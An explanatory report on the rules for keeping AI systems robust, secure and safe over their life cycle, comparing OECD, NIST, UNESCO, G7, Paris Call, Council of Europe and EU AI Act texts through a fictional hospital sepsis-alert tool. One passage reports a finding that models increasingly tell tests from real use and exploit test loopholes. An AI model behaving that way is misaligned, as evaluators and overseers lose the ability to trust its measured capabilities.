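# Keeping AI systems robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle: the requirements and the continual assessment of risk

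## What the requirement says and what its terms mean

Many governments expect AI systems to be robust, secure and safe from the first design until they are switched off. An early and widely used statement of this expectation is principle 1.4 of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 countries. The Recommendation was the first AI standard that governments agreed among themselves. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed a version of its principles a month later, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. Unlike the EU AI Act, the Recommendation is not legally binding, but it is a political commitment that the OECD expects adherents to do their best to keep.

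The core of principle 1.4 is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, so that they work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions".

In this fictional example, a hospital uses an AI tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company that develops the tool and supplies it under its own name is the provider, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. The tool reads each patient's record, including the free-text notes that doctors and nurses type, and raises an alarm when sepsis looks likely. It covers 10,000 admissions a year, and 600 of these patients develop sepsis. The tool detects 80% of the 600 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,400.

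| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 480 | 940 | 1,420 |
| No alarm | 120 | 8,460 | 8,580 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

That is about four alarms a day, of which roughly one in three is right.

### The clauses of principle 1.4

The life cycle has seven phases in the OECD's definition:

1. plan and design;
2. collect and process data;
3. build models, or adapt existing ones to specific tasks;
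4. test, evaluate, verify and validate;
5. make the system available for use;
6. operate and monitor it;
7. retire it.

The OECD adds that these phases often repeat and need not come in this order. Suppose the hospital notices, while operating the tool, that it misses many cases on the maternity ward. The provider collects records from that ward, retrains the model and tests it again while the old version keeps running. It then deploys the new version and retires the old one on the same day. A safety check that belongs only to "the testing phase" could happen several times in this process, or not at all if the provider regards the retraining as maintenance.

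The usual terms for conditions of use come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards for any kind of product. Intended use is use that follows the information supplied with the product. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The sepsis tool's manual might tell nurses to keep doing their own checks. A nurse on a busy night who takes the absence of an alert as an all-clear is misusing the tool, but the provider could have foreseen this, so the instruction in the manual does not solve the problem. Adverse conditions extend beyond misuse to include garbled records, network failures and attacks.

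The word "foreseeable" also limits the duty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a slightly wider aim in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that it is now revising. NIST wants systems to be robust even in uses that nobody anticipated at first, at least enough to keep potential harm to people low in unexpected settings.

The OECD sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk. Its commentary on the principle, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, points to existing law. Consumer protection rules, for example, already identify unreasonable safety risks, and governments have to work out how far those rules apply to AI. The principle alone therefore doesn't settle whether 120 missed cases a year are too many. The answer depends a good deal on how many cases the staff would miss without the tool and what a better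 tool would cost.

The second clause of principle 1.4, added in May 2024, says that mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", for people to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. In the report that proposed the change, the OECD (2024) connected it with the debate about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the safety summit that the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. The clause also applies to more ordinary systems. For the sepsis tool, overriding means that a doctor can dismiss an alarm or start treatment without one. Repair means that the provider can correct a fault. Safe decommissioning means that the hospital can switch the tool off without leaving patients unwatched, which is difficult if the nurses stopped doing their own screening rounds long ago.

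A third clause, on protecting the integrity of information, responds to misinformation from generative AI and has little relevance to a tool like this one.

### Where the duty of continual assessment stands

According to the OECD website's summary of principle 1.4, potential risks "should be continually assessed and managed". That wording does not appear in the Recommendation itself, and the current principle 1.4 has no clause on assessing risk. The requirement is in principle 1.5, on accountability, under which those who build, deploy or operate AI should apply systematic risk management to each phase of the life cycle "on an ongoing basis".

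The OECD's 2019 wording put this duty, to be carried out "on a continuous basis", in principle 1.4, where the G20 principles of June 2019 still have it. The OECD's 2024 revision moved it to its current place, along with the duty of traceability, which means keeping records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system so that somebody can later work out why it produced its outputs.

| | 2019 wording | Since May 2024 |
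|---|---|---|
| Risks that systems should not pose | Unreasonable safety risk (1.4) | Unreasonable safety or security risk (1.4) |
| Override, repair, decommission | No clause | 1.4 |
| Traceability | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Ongoing risk management | 1.4 | 1.5, with a new call for co-operation between developers, suppliers, users and others |
| Examples of risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Harmful bias; human rights, including safety, security and privacy; labour and intellectual property rights |
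| Life cycle | Four phases, with retirement as a decision during operation | Seven phases, with retirement as one of them |

The OECD said it moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle because they serve all the principles, including fairness and transparency. It considered the new definition of the life cycle, which lists more phases, clearer but the same in substance.

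The move matters because principle 1.4 describes how systems should be, whereas principle 1.5 sets out what people should do, according to their role, the context and their "ability to act". The hospital sees what happens to the patients but cannot inspect the inside of the model, and the provider is in the opposite position. Neither can assess the risk well alone, which is presumably why the 2024 wording adds co-operation. Accountability also includes being able to show the work, so a hospital that reviewed its tool every month but kept no records would fall short. The OECD's commentary on the principle, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, gives the examples of documents on key decisions and, where justified, audits.

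The OECD does not specify how often "ongoing" assessment must take place. The change from "continuous" to "ongoing" seems to make no difference in substance. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* describes risk management as an iterative process in which the findings of one stage feed into the others. On that reading, findings from the wards should be grounds for reconsidering a design decision, even when no review is scheduled.

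### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

The ISO/IEC guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This probability depends on exposure to the hazardous situation, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether the harm can be avoided or limited.

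This breakdown helps with the sepsis tool because not every missed case leads to injury. Each year 600 patients could be harmed by a missed alarm, and for 120 of them the alarm fails. Some of those 120 escape harm because a nurse notices the fever. If staff caught half of the missed cases in time, the other 60 patients would be treated late, and not all of them would be worse off. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowledge of the ward as well as the software. The 940 false alarms are a different hazard, more frequent and usually less severe. They lead to unnecessary antibiotics and to staff learning to ignore the alarm.

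Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. If the hospital orders a nurse to check every patient twice a day whatever the sepsis tool shows, fewer missed cases end in harm, and the risk that is left is residual. Some risk always remains, so ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. They advise using a different adjective where possible, such as "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". ISO/IEC use "tolerable" much as the OECD uses "reasonable". Anyone who calls the sepsis tool safe implies that somebody has weighed and accepted its residual risk, and it is fair to ask who that was and what limit they applied.

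### Reliability, robustness and security

Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST takes this definition from an international technical specification. The phrase "under given conditions" matters most because it limits a claim of reliability to the expected conditions.

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) define robustness as maintaining specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. They drew on 74 earlier studies and put their proposed audit requirements to 128 practitioners. They stress that robustness is specific to the condition. An image classifier that stays accurate when testers add random noise to the pictures may still fail in fog. A claim of robustness is therefore complete only if it names the system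 or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the change it must withstand and the acceptance criterion, which is the limit the result has to meet.

Security is resistance to deliberate attempts to alter a system, misuse it or extract information from it. NIST's examples include inputs crafted to cause errors, the poisoning of training data, and the theft of models. The OECD, however, counts the ability to withstand digital attacks as part of robustness, while NIST treats "resilience", the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event, as one part of security. In practice, intent is the useful distinction, because attackers, unlike faults, adapt to the defences.

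A system can easily be reliable without being robust. Suppose the sepsis tool detects 80% of cases month after month, as long as the notes come from the hospital's own doctors. Then a group of doctors arrives from elsewhere with a different shorthand, and detection among their patients drops to half. The tool was reliable under the conditions the provider designed it for, but it was not robust to a change in how people write.

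A better version of the tool would still catch 80% of cases when the shorthand, the ward or the quality of the record changed. It would be robust to those changes but would still miss 120 patients a year. If the nurses had stopped looking for sepsis themselves, nobody would catch those patients, and the hospital might be worse off than before it bought the tool. Robustness keeps performance steady, but whether that performance is good enough depends partly on things outside the software, such as whether nurses still look for sepsis.

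The OECD uses the connected car to illustrate how security affects safety. A car with sound brakes passes every mechanical inspection even if its network connection has a weakness, but an attacker could use that weakness to interfere with the brakes and cause an accident. A safety assessment that left the network to another department would miss this hazard, even if the engineers had tested the brakes correctly.

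### Why one test at release cannot settle the matter

A provider that tests the sepsis tool before release learns how one version performed on one set of records. That result may no longer hold if the provider updates the model, the mix of patients shifts, or the hospital starts to record blood pressure differently. The last two are examples of drift, the common name for changes in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Owotogbe and colleagues list changes in the incoming data, the deployed model and the conditions of use as reasons why evidence of robustness goes out of date. If detection fell from the 80% recorded in the test report to 70%, the tool would miss 180 patients a year instead of 120, and the report would no longer reflect its performance.

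People also change. Nurses who double-checked every alarm in the first month may trust the tool or ignore it by the sixth, and either habit alters the risk even though the software is the same. Attackers learn from failed attempts and from each other, so a security test covers only the methods the testers knew at the time.

Knowledge of the risks also changes, and so does the level of risk considered tolerable. ISO/IEC call for a review of that level, in particular when advances in technology or knowledge make improvements affordable. By that reasoning, an unchanged tool can stop being acceptably safe because a rival tool now finds 90% of cases at the same price.

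A test can also mislead from the start, and this problem has grown with general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until after release. Lee Tiedrich adds, in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a July 2026 post on the OECD's blog, that test environments can differ materially from the real world. Repeating a misleading test would only repeat its error, so somebody has to compare its results with what happens in use.

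The hospital can at least count the sepsis tool's patients, misses and late treatments. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post on the same blog in December 2026, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé reserve "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a harm, its severity, or both. They put many emerging AI risks in this category. People may know that a model can help with certain cyberattacks, but not how many more attacks will follow. The three advise policymakers in that position to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and preserve the capacity to adapt. The power to override, repair or withdraw a system then matters more, since no estimate made at release can show that nobody will need it.

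## What international principles and laws ask for

The OECD Recommendation is one of several texts that call for robust, secure and safe AI. Each text's effect on an organisation depends on whom it addresses, which systems it covers and the consequences of ignoring it. Several of the best known address governments, so a company cannot breach them. Of the texts below, only the EU AI Act puts legal duties directly on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which it regulates most strictly short of a ban, and those duties have not started yet.

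### Principles and voluntary frameworks

The ministers who adopted the G20's version of the OECD principles called it non-binding. Its main effect was to extend the principles to large economies outside the OECD, such as China and India.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in November 2021, covers more countries than the OECD's principles and uses stricter language. The OECD rules out "unreasonable" risk, whereas UNESCO's members agreed that safety and security risks should be "addressed, prevented and eliminated" throughout the life cycle. Engineers cannot eliminate every risk, and governments may have found the phrase easier to accept because it does not bind them. Most of the Recommendation's measures are for governments to carry out, such as setting up procedures for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems, particularly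 those that public authorities use, so they would affect a hospital only if its own government acted on them.

The G7's Hiroshima Process code of conduct, from October 2023, lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including large general-purpose models. The first is to identify, evaluate and reduce risks across the life cycle, before release and during use. The second is to look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release. The code is voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Outsiders can now compare companies on the same points, but they are relying on each company's description of its own practice.

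Any organisation can use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, for any AI system. NIST sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies, name the people responsible and decide how often they review the risks. This function runs through the other three.
- **Map:** describe the context in which people will use the system and find out what could go wrong there.
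- **Measure:** test for those risks and track them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to act on, act, and watch the result.

For the sepsis tool, the hospital's board would make someone accountable for it and set the review dates. A team that included night nurses would point out that staff may take the absence of an alert as an all-clear. Someone would then count missed cases and late treatments, and the hospital would decide whether to add a screening round, ask for retraining or switch the tool off. NIST's more detailed list of outcomes includes regular safety evaluation, monitoring after deployment and a way to deactivate a system that performs outside its intended use. NIST does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so two hospitals could both follow the framework, and one could accept 120 missed cases a year while the other rejected the tool.

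A buyer can give a voluntary framework some force by writing it into the purchase contract. For many hospitals, this is probably the quickest way to create an enforceable duty.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026, concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The developers who signed promised to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Their commitment to outside testing is weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders test a model could argue that refusing is consistent with its existing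 practice.

In another passage, all the signatories promise "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without that qualification. The promise is part of a commitment to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so it requires little until an authority sets or recognises such standards. The developers only "recognize the importance" of internal rules that make risk management continuous.

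Sources differ on who signed the Paris declaration. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) names nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc also reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration is too weak to constrain its signatories. That seems right, because they set no common limit on risk and no penalty for breaking a promise.

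### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 12 of this Framework Convention requires each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. These measures "could include" requirements for quality and security throughout the life cycle, but the wording is loose enough that a government could comply by doing very little.

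Article 16 is firmer, requiring each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must apply repeatedly through the life cycle and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also require testing before first use and again after a significant modification. Such a modification is a reassessment trigger, an event named in advance that obliges somebody to assess the risk again. Most of the voluntary texts call for "ongoing" or "continuous" work without naming any such event.

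The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party to the convention chooses how to address the risks and declares its choice. The EU filed such a declaration when it ratified the treaty, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. In the summer of 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no date of entry into force for the EU. Even once it is in force, the convention will bind governments and affect companies through domestic law,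 which in the EU mainly means the AI Act.

### What the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems

The AI Act applies directly in every member state and covers providers elsewhere who sell into the EU. A company that breaches the duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

An AI system is high-risk under the act in either of two cases. The first is when the system is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those for medical devices, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment. The second is when the system is used for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement.

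Article 9 obliges the provider to run a risk management system, which the act defines as a continuous, iterative process throughout the life cycle, with regular and systematic review. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then adds any risks found in data from actual use and adopts measures to address the risks it has identified. Design changes come first, then protective measures for risks that design cannot remove, then information and training for the deployer. The residual risk, for each hazard and overall, must be one the provider judges acceptable. The provider must also test the AI system before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

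Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. The provider of the sepsis tool does not have to solve the hospital's shortage of night nurses, but it does have to consider that tired nurses may rely too much on the tool, because it can reduce that risk by changing the display or the warnings.

**Article 15** covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. All three must reach an "appropriate" level, and the system must keep to that level consistently for its whole life cycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The full text in the European Commission's *Article 15* also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. For the sepsis tool, a fail-safe might be a visible notice on the ward's screens whenever the tool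 loses its connection to the patient records, so that staff don't take a lack of alerts to mean that no patient is at risk.

The same article covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the sepsis tool keeps learning from the hospital's records. It raises an alarm, a doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient never develops full sepsis. The record now shows an alarm and no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. After enough such cases, the model could learn not to raise alarms for the patients it had been helping. Article 15 obliges providers of systems that learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back in this way. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argue that the article's general duty may still apply to systems with a fixed model if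 accuracy suffers, because their outputs can also change what they later measure.

On security, the act names the attacks that technical measures must address "where appropriate":

- data poisoning, which corrupts the training data;
- model poisoning, which corrupts components that somebody else has already trained;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs crafted to cause a mistake;
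- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data.

The list ends with "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues could not find an established meaning for in machine learning research. They propose reading it as flaws that let an attacker exploit weaknesses specific to AI.

Once a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that it still meets the requirements. The results go back into the Article 9 process. Together the two articles turn the principle of continual assessment into a legal duty, although the act doesn't fix how often the provider must repeat the assessment.

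The provider carries most of these duties, but the deployer has its own, mainly in Article 26.

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Runs the Article 9 process | Uses the system according to the instructions |
| Performance | Builds the system to the Article 15 level and declares its accuracy | Keeps the input data it controls relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
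| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data under a written plan | Watches the system in operation and informs the provider |
| A risk appears | Investigates, corrects, and if necessary withdraws or recalls | Suspends use and informs the provider and the authority |

A deployer can become a provider without intending to. If the hospital's data team retrained the sepsis tool on local records, and this amounted to a substantial modification, the hospital would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would have to hand over documentation, explain known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change from the start.

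### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for the product route from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so the monitoring duty is presumably delayed too.

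The stated reasons are that technical standards and guidance are late and that member states have been slow to set up the national authorities. The lawmakers thought keeping the old date would have raised costs by more than it was worth. Their case is reasonable, because a provider that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would contain, pay for the work, and perhaps pay again once they appeared. Small firms can least afford that. Supervision would also have been uneven with some authorities not yet in place, and providers in different countries could have received different answers to the same question.

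The first objection to the delay is that people whom an automated system screens out of a job will go sixteen months longer than planned without any assurance that its provider ran an Article 9 process. The lawmakers wrote that they meant to simplify the rules without lowering the level of protection. That may be true once the rules apply, but it's hard to see how protection isn't lower in the meantime.

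The act applies to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. Under the 2026 regulation, if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Every month the start date is delayed therefore adds to the number of systems that may never have to comply. The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, even though the law calls for continual improvement. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

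On balance, the delay looks easier to defend than the exemption it enlarges. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. But companies may doubt that, because lawmakers moved the last date within a week of its arrival.

### Harmonised standards

The missing standards matter because the act leaves most of the technical detail to them. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the recognised European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that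 it fails the requirements. Use of the standards is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow them has to demonstrate by other means that its system meets the requirements.

The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023. Its request covers ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By that update, one standard had completed the process, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. The Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The rest were still in development, including the draft on risk management,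 prEN 18228.

EN 18286 helps a provider to organise its work, and the Commission asked for it to include processes for monitoring after sale. It does not specify how much the sepsis tool's detection may fall when the shorthand in the notes changes. The provider also cannot use the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 instead, although many companies already use it for managing AI. The Commission considers that ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the act requires.

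High-risk systems also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if they meet the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The sepsis tool cannot comply this way because the Act excludes medical devices.

Standards bodies are private organisations, and their committees will decide much of what "appropriate" means in practice. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). People affected by a standard have an interest in knowing who argued for what while the committee drafted it.

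### What the open words demand

Until the standards arrive, providers have to work from the text of the act, which seems to set two different requirements for robustness. The first paragraph of Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, while the fourth requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general principle, which for robustness means "as resilient as possible".

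Taken alone, that duty would have no end, since a provider can nearly always add another backup or test on another ward. Other articles limit it. The provider must take account of the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and must strike an appropriate balance between the act's requirements. It may leave a residual risk if that risk is acceptable. Because the state of the art changes, Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider has to determine the appropriate level again at regular intervals. The word "possible" probably still has some effect, and a provider that leaves out a known and affordable protection should expect to have to explain why.

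The act requires systems only to be "resilient" against deliberate attacks, not "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues suggest that this standard is slightly lower than the one for errors because a provider has more control over its own errors than over what outsiders do. Nobody can foresee every attack, so the law could not sensibly demand complete resistance.

The OECD's term, "unreasonable" risk, concerns what happens to people, so it depends partly on where the system is used. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "appropriate" robustness, which is a property of the product. A mediocre sepsis tool could therefore do little harm on a ward where nurses keep up their own checks and still fall short of Article 15.

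The choice of metric can matter as much as the wording of the requirement, and the act leaves that choice largely to the provider. Nolte and colleagues warn that a system may look more robust under some metrics than others. Researchers commonly measure robustness by comparing accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy after a change, but accuracy can mislead. If it means the share of all patients classified correctly, the sepsis tool scores 89.4% (480 correct alarms and 8,460 correct silences among 10,000 admissions), while a tool that never raised an alarm would score 94%.

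Now suppose that a new shorthand halves detection across the hospital, from 80% to 40%, and false alarms stay the same.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases detected | 480 | 240 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 120 | 360 |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89.4% | 87.0% |

A provider could report a loss of 2.4 percentage points and call the tool robust, even though the number of missed patients had tripled. Article 15 does not expressly forbid this metric, but a provider that chose it would struggle to show under Article 9 that the metric suited a tool meant to find sepsis.

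The word "consistently" raises a similar difficulty. Nolte and colleagues note that the act does not define consistent performance or the life cycle over which it must last. They suggest that low variance over time could serve as a measure, but add that some variation is unavoidable. In an average month, 50 of the hospital's patients develop sepsis. If the tool's true detection rate stayed at 80%, the monthly figure would still vary by chance, falling between about 69% and 91% in 19 months out of 20. A tool that had not changed would therefore break a rule that monthly detection must never fall below 75%.

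There is a good case for open wording, because the same articles have to cover exam marking, border control and medical devices, and no single number would suit them all. A figure written into the law in 2024 would by now be too low for some systems, and changing it would take another act of the European Parliament and Council. EU product law has long set general requirements in legislation and left the detail to standards, which experts can revise more quickly.

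That defence depends on the standards existing. Without them, the open wording favours companies that can pay lawyers to interpret it, and each authority has to settle the meaning case by case. In its impact assessment, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission reasoned that a serious business would make its product work anyway and that the rules were there to make substandard operators improve. Those operators are the most likely to read "appropriate" as whatever they already do, so the open wording does least to change the businesses that most need to improve. The critics are therefore right about the present, though they mostly want clearer standards and guidance rather than numbers in the act itself.

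A provider that has to decide now can at least document its reasoning so that an authority could follow it. For the sepsis tool, it would record why it chose detection rate as a metric, what limit it set, and how rival tools perform. It would also record which protections it considered and rejected, who accepted the residual risk, and when that person will review the decision.

### Which texts apply to the sepsis tool

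| Text | Addressee | Force | Life-cycle duty | Reassessment duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and G20 principles | Governments and those who build or use AI | Political commitment | Robust, secure and safe throughout | Ongoing risk management |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Mainly governments | Non-binding | Prevent and eliminate safety and security risks | Impact assessment and monitoring |
| G7 code of conduct | Developers of the most advanced systems | Voluntary, with public reports | Manage risks before and after release | Look for vulnerabilities and misuse after release |
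| NIST framework | Any organisation | Voluntary | Govern, map, measure, manage | Periodic review, at intervals the organisation sets |
| Paris Call | Governments and frontier developers that signed | Political promise | Follow standards that authorities recognise | Recognises the importance of continuous risk management |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Binding once in force | Promote reliability | Iterative, with new tests after significant changes where appropriate |
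| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, from 2027 or 2028 | Risk management for the entire life cycle | Regular systematic review |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, from 2027 or 2028 | Consistent accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None stated, but the appropriate level moves with the state of the art |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, in practice from the same dates | Monitoring throughout the system's lifetime | Check that the system still complies |

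If the hospital is in the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, and a tool for a condition as dangerous as sepsis needs certification by an outside body. This makes the tool high-risk under the AI Act by the product route, so the Act's duties apply from 2 August 2028. Medical device law already requires the provider to manage risks and monitor the tool after sale.

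How the hospital uses the tool could bring that date forward. The act's list of sensitive uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients. If the provider also marketed the tool for deciding whom the emergency department sees first, the tool would fall under both routes. The European Union's 2026 regulation requires such a system to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but does not expressly set which starting date applies. A cautious provider would work towards December 2027.

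The act may never apply to the tool if the provider sells it before August 2028 and leaves its design unchanged. The exception is a tool intended for public authorities, and it is unclear whether a public hospital counts as one. Retraining the model to catch the cases it misses on the maternity ward might count as a significant change, which would make all of the act's duties apply at once. The provider would then have a financial reason to delay an improvement that patients need.

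The exact list of duties is also not yet settled. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. In those areas it can limit duties under the Act, including those under Articles 9 to 15. Some of the risk management rules for the sepsis tool might then come from medical device law alone.

The G7 code and the Paris Call do not address the provider unless it develops frontier models itself. They could still matter if the tool uses another company's large language model to read the doctors' notes. The provider would then depend on that company to disclose the model's weaknesses and warn of changes to it. Under the amended AI Act, the provider and this supplier must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The hospital is not a party to that agreement, so before buying the tool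 it would do well to ask whether the supplier must give advance notice of changes to the model.

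## What companies commit themselves to

International principles and laws leave most limits open, so the companies that build AI write many of the working rules themselves. They usually begin with a short list of public principles. Microsoft has six, including reliability and safety. A principle this short does not specify how many errors are acceptable or what engineers should do when the system fails, so some companies add internal rules that turn it into tasks, documents and approvals.

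Outsiders can judge a rule that a company sets for itself by checking whether it names something to measure, a limit, somebody with the power to refuse, and a consequence if the system misses the limit.

### Microsoft's Standard of 2022

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) is still worth studying, although the company has since rewritten its rules, because it is unusually specific for a company policy. It divided each principle into goals and each goal into numbered requirements. Reliability and safety had three goals, RS1 to RS3, which applied to all of Microsoft's AI systems.

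Under RS1, a product team had to write down what reliable and safe behaviour meant for its system and an acceptable error rate. It also had to identify the "operational factors" that affected reliability, such as input quality, and set an acceptable range for each. The team then tested the system before release and decided how often to repeat the tests. If the system could not meet its limits, the team had to reconsider which uses to offer it for.

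If the provider of the sepsis tool had followed RS1, it might have written that the tool could miss at most 20% of sepsis cases and wrongly flag at most 10% of other patients. It would have added that these limits applied as long as a nurse had recorded the patient's temperature and blood pressure in the last six hours and the notes used the hospital's usual shorthand. When doctors who used a different shorthand arrived, everyone could have seen that their patients fell outside the tested range.

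RS2 required the team to list predictable failures, including missed cases and false alarms, and work out whom they would affect. The team had to prevent each failure by design if possible, provide a fallback if not, and train the people in charge of the system. Article 9 of the EU AI Act now prescribes roughly the same order. The team also had to estimate how long people would take to start using the fallback. For failures that nobody had predicted, it needed a plan to roll the system back to an earlier version and had to state how long a complete rollback would take.

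Those times matter a good deal, since a promise to act "promptly" could mean three hours or three days. If a faulty update took three days to roll back, about five of the 600 sepsis patients the hospital sees each year would arrive while it was still running.

RS3 covered the period after release. The team had to list its monitoring methods, including channels for customers and the public to report problems. For each channel, it had to state which events it would watch, how often it would review them and when it would involve Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Whenever somebody found a new use for the system, or the conditions of use changed, the team had to decide whether the system could support this as it stood, only after more work, or not at all. For example, if a hospital began using the sepsis tool on children, the provider would have had to test it for that use or tell customers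 that it did not support it.

Microsoft separately required teams to review each system's impact assessment at least once a year, before each new release stage and whenever they added an intended use. The AI Act, by comparison, sets no interval for such reviews.

The Standard was weaker on limits and consequences. Each team set its own acceptable error rate, so it could in principle choose the rate its system already achieved. Reviewers had to approve the impact assessment before development started, but they were chosen through the company's own compliance process. If a released system stopped meeting a target, the team had to consult those reviewers and plan how to close the gap, but it did not have to withdraw the system. Even when evidence showed that a system was unfit for one of its intended uses, discontinuing it was only one option.

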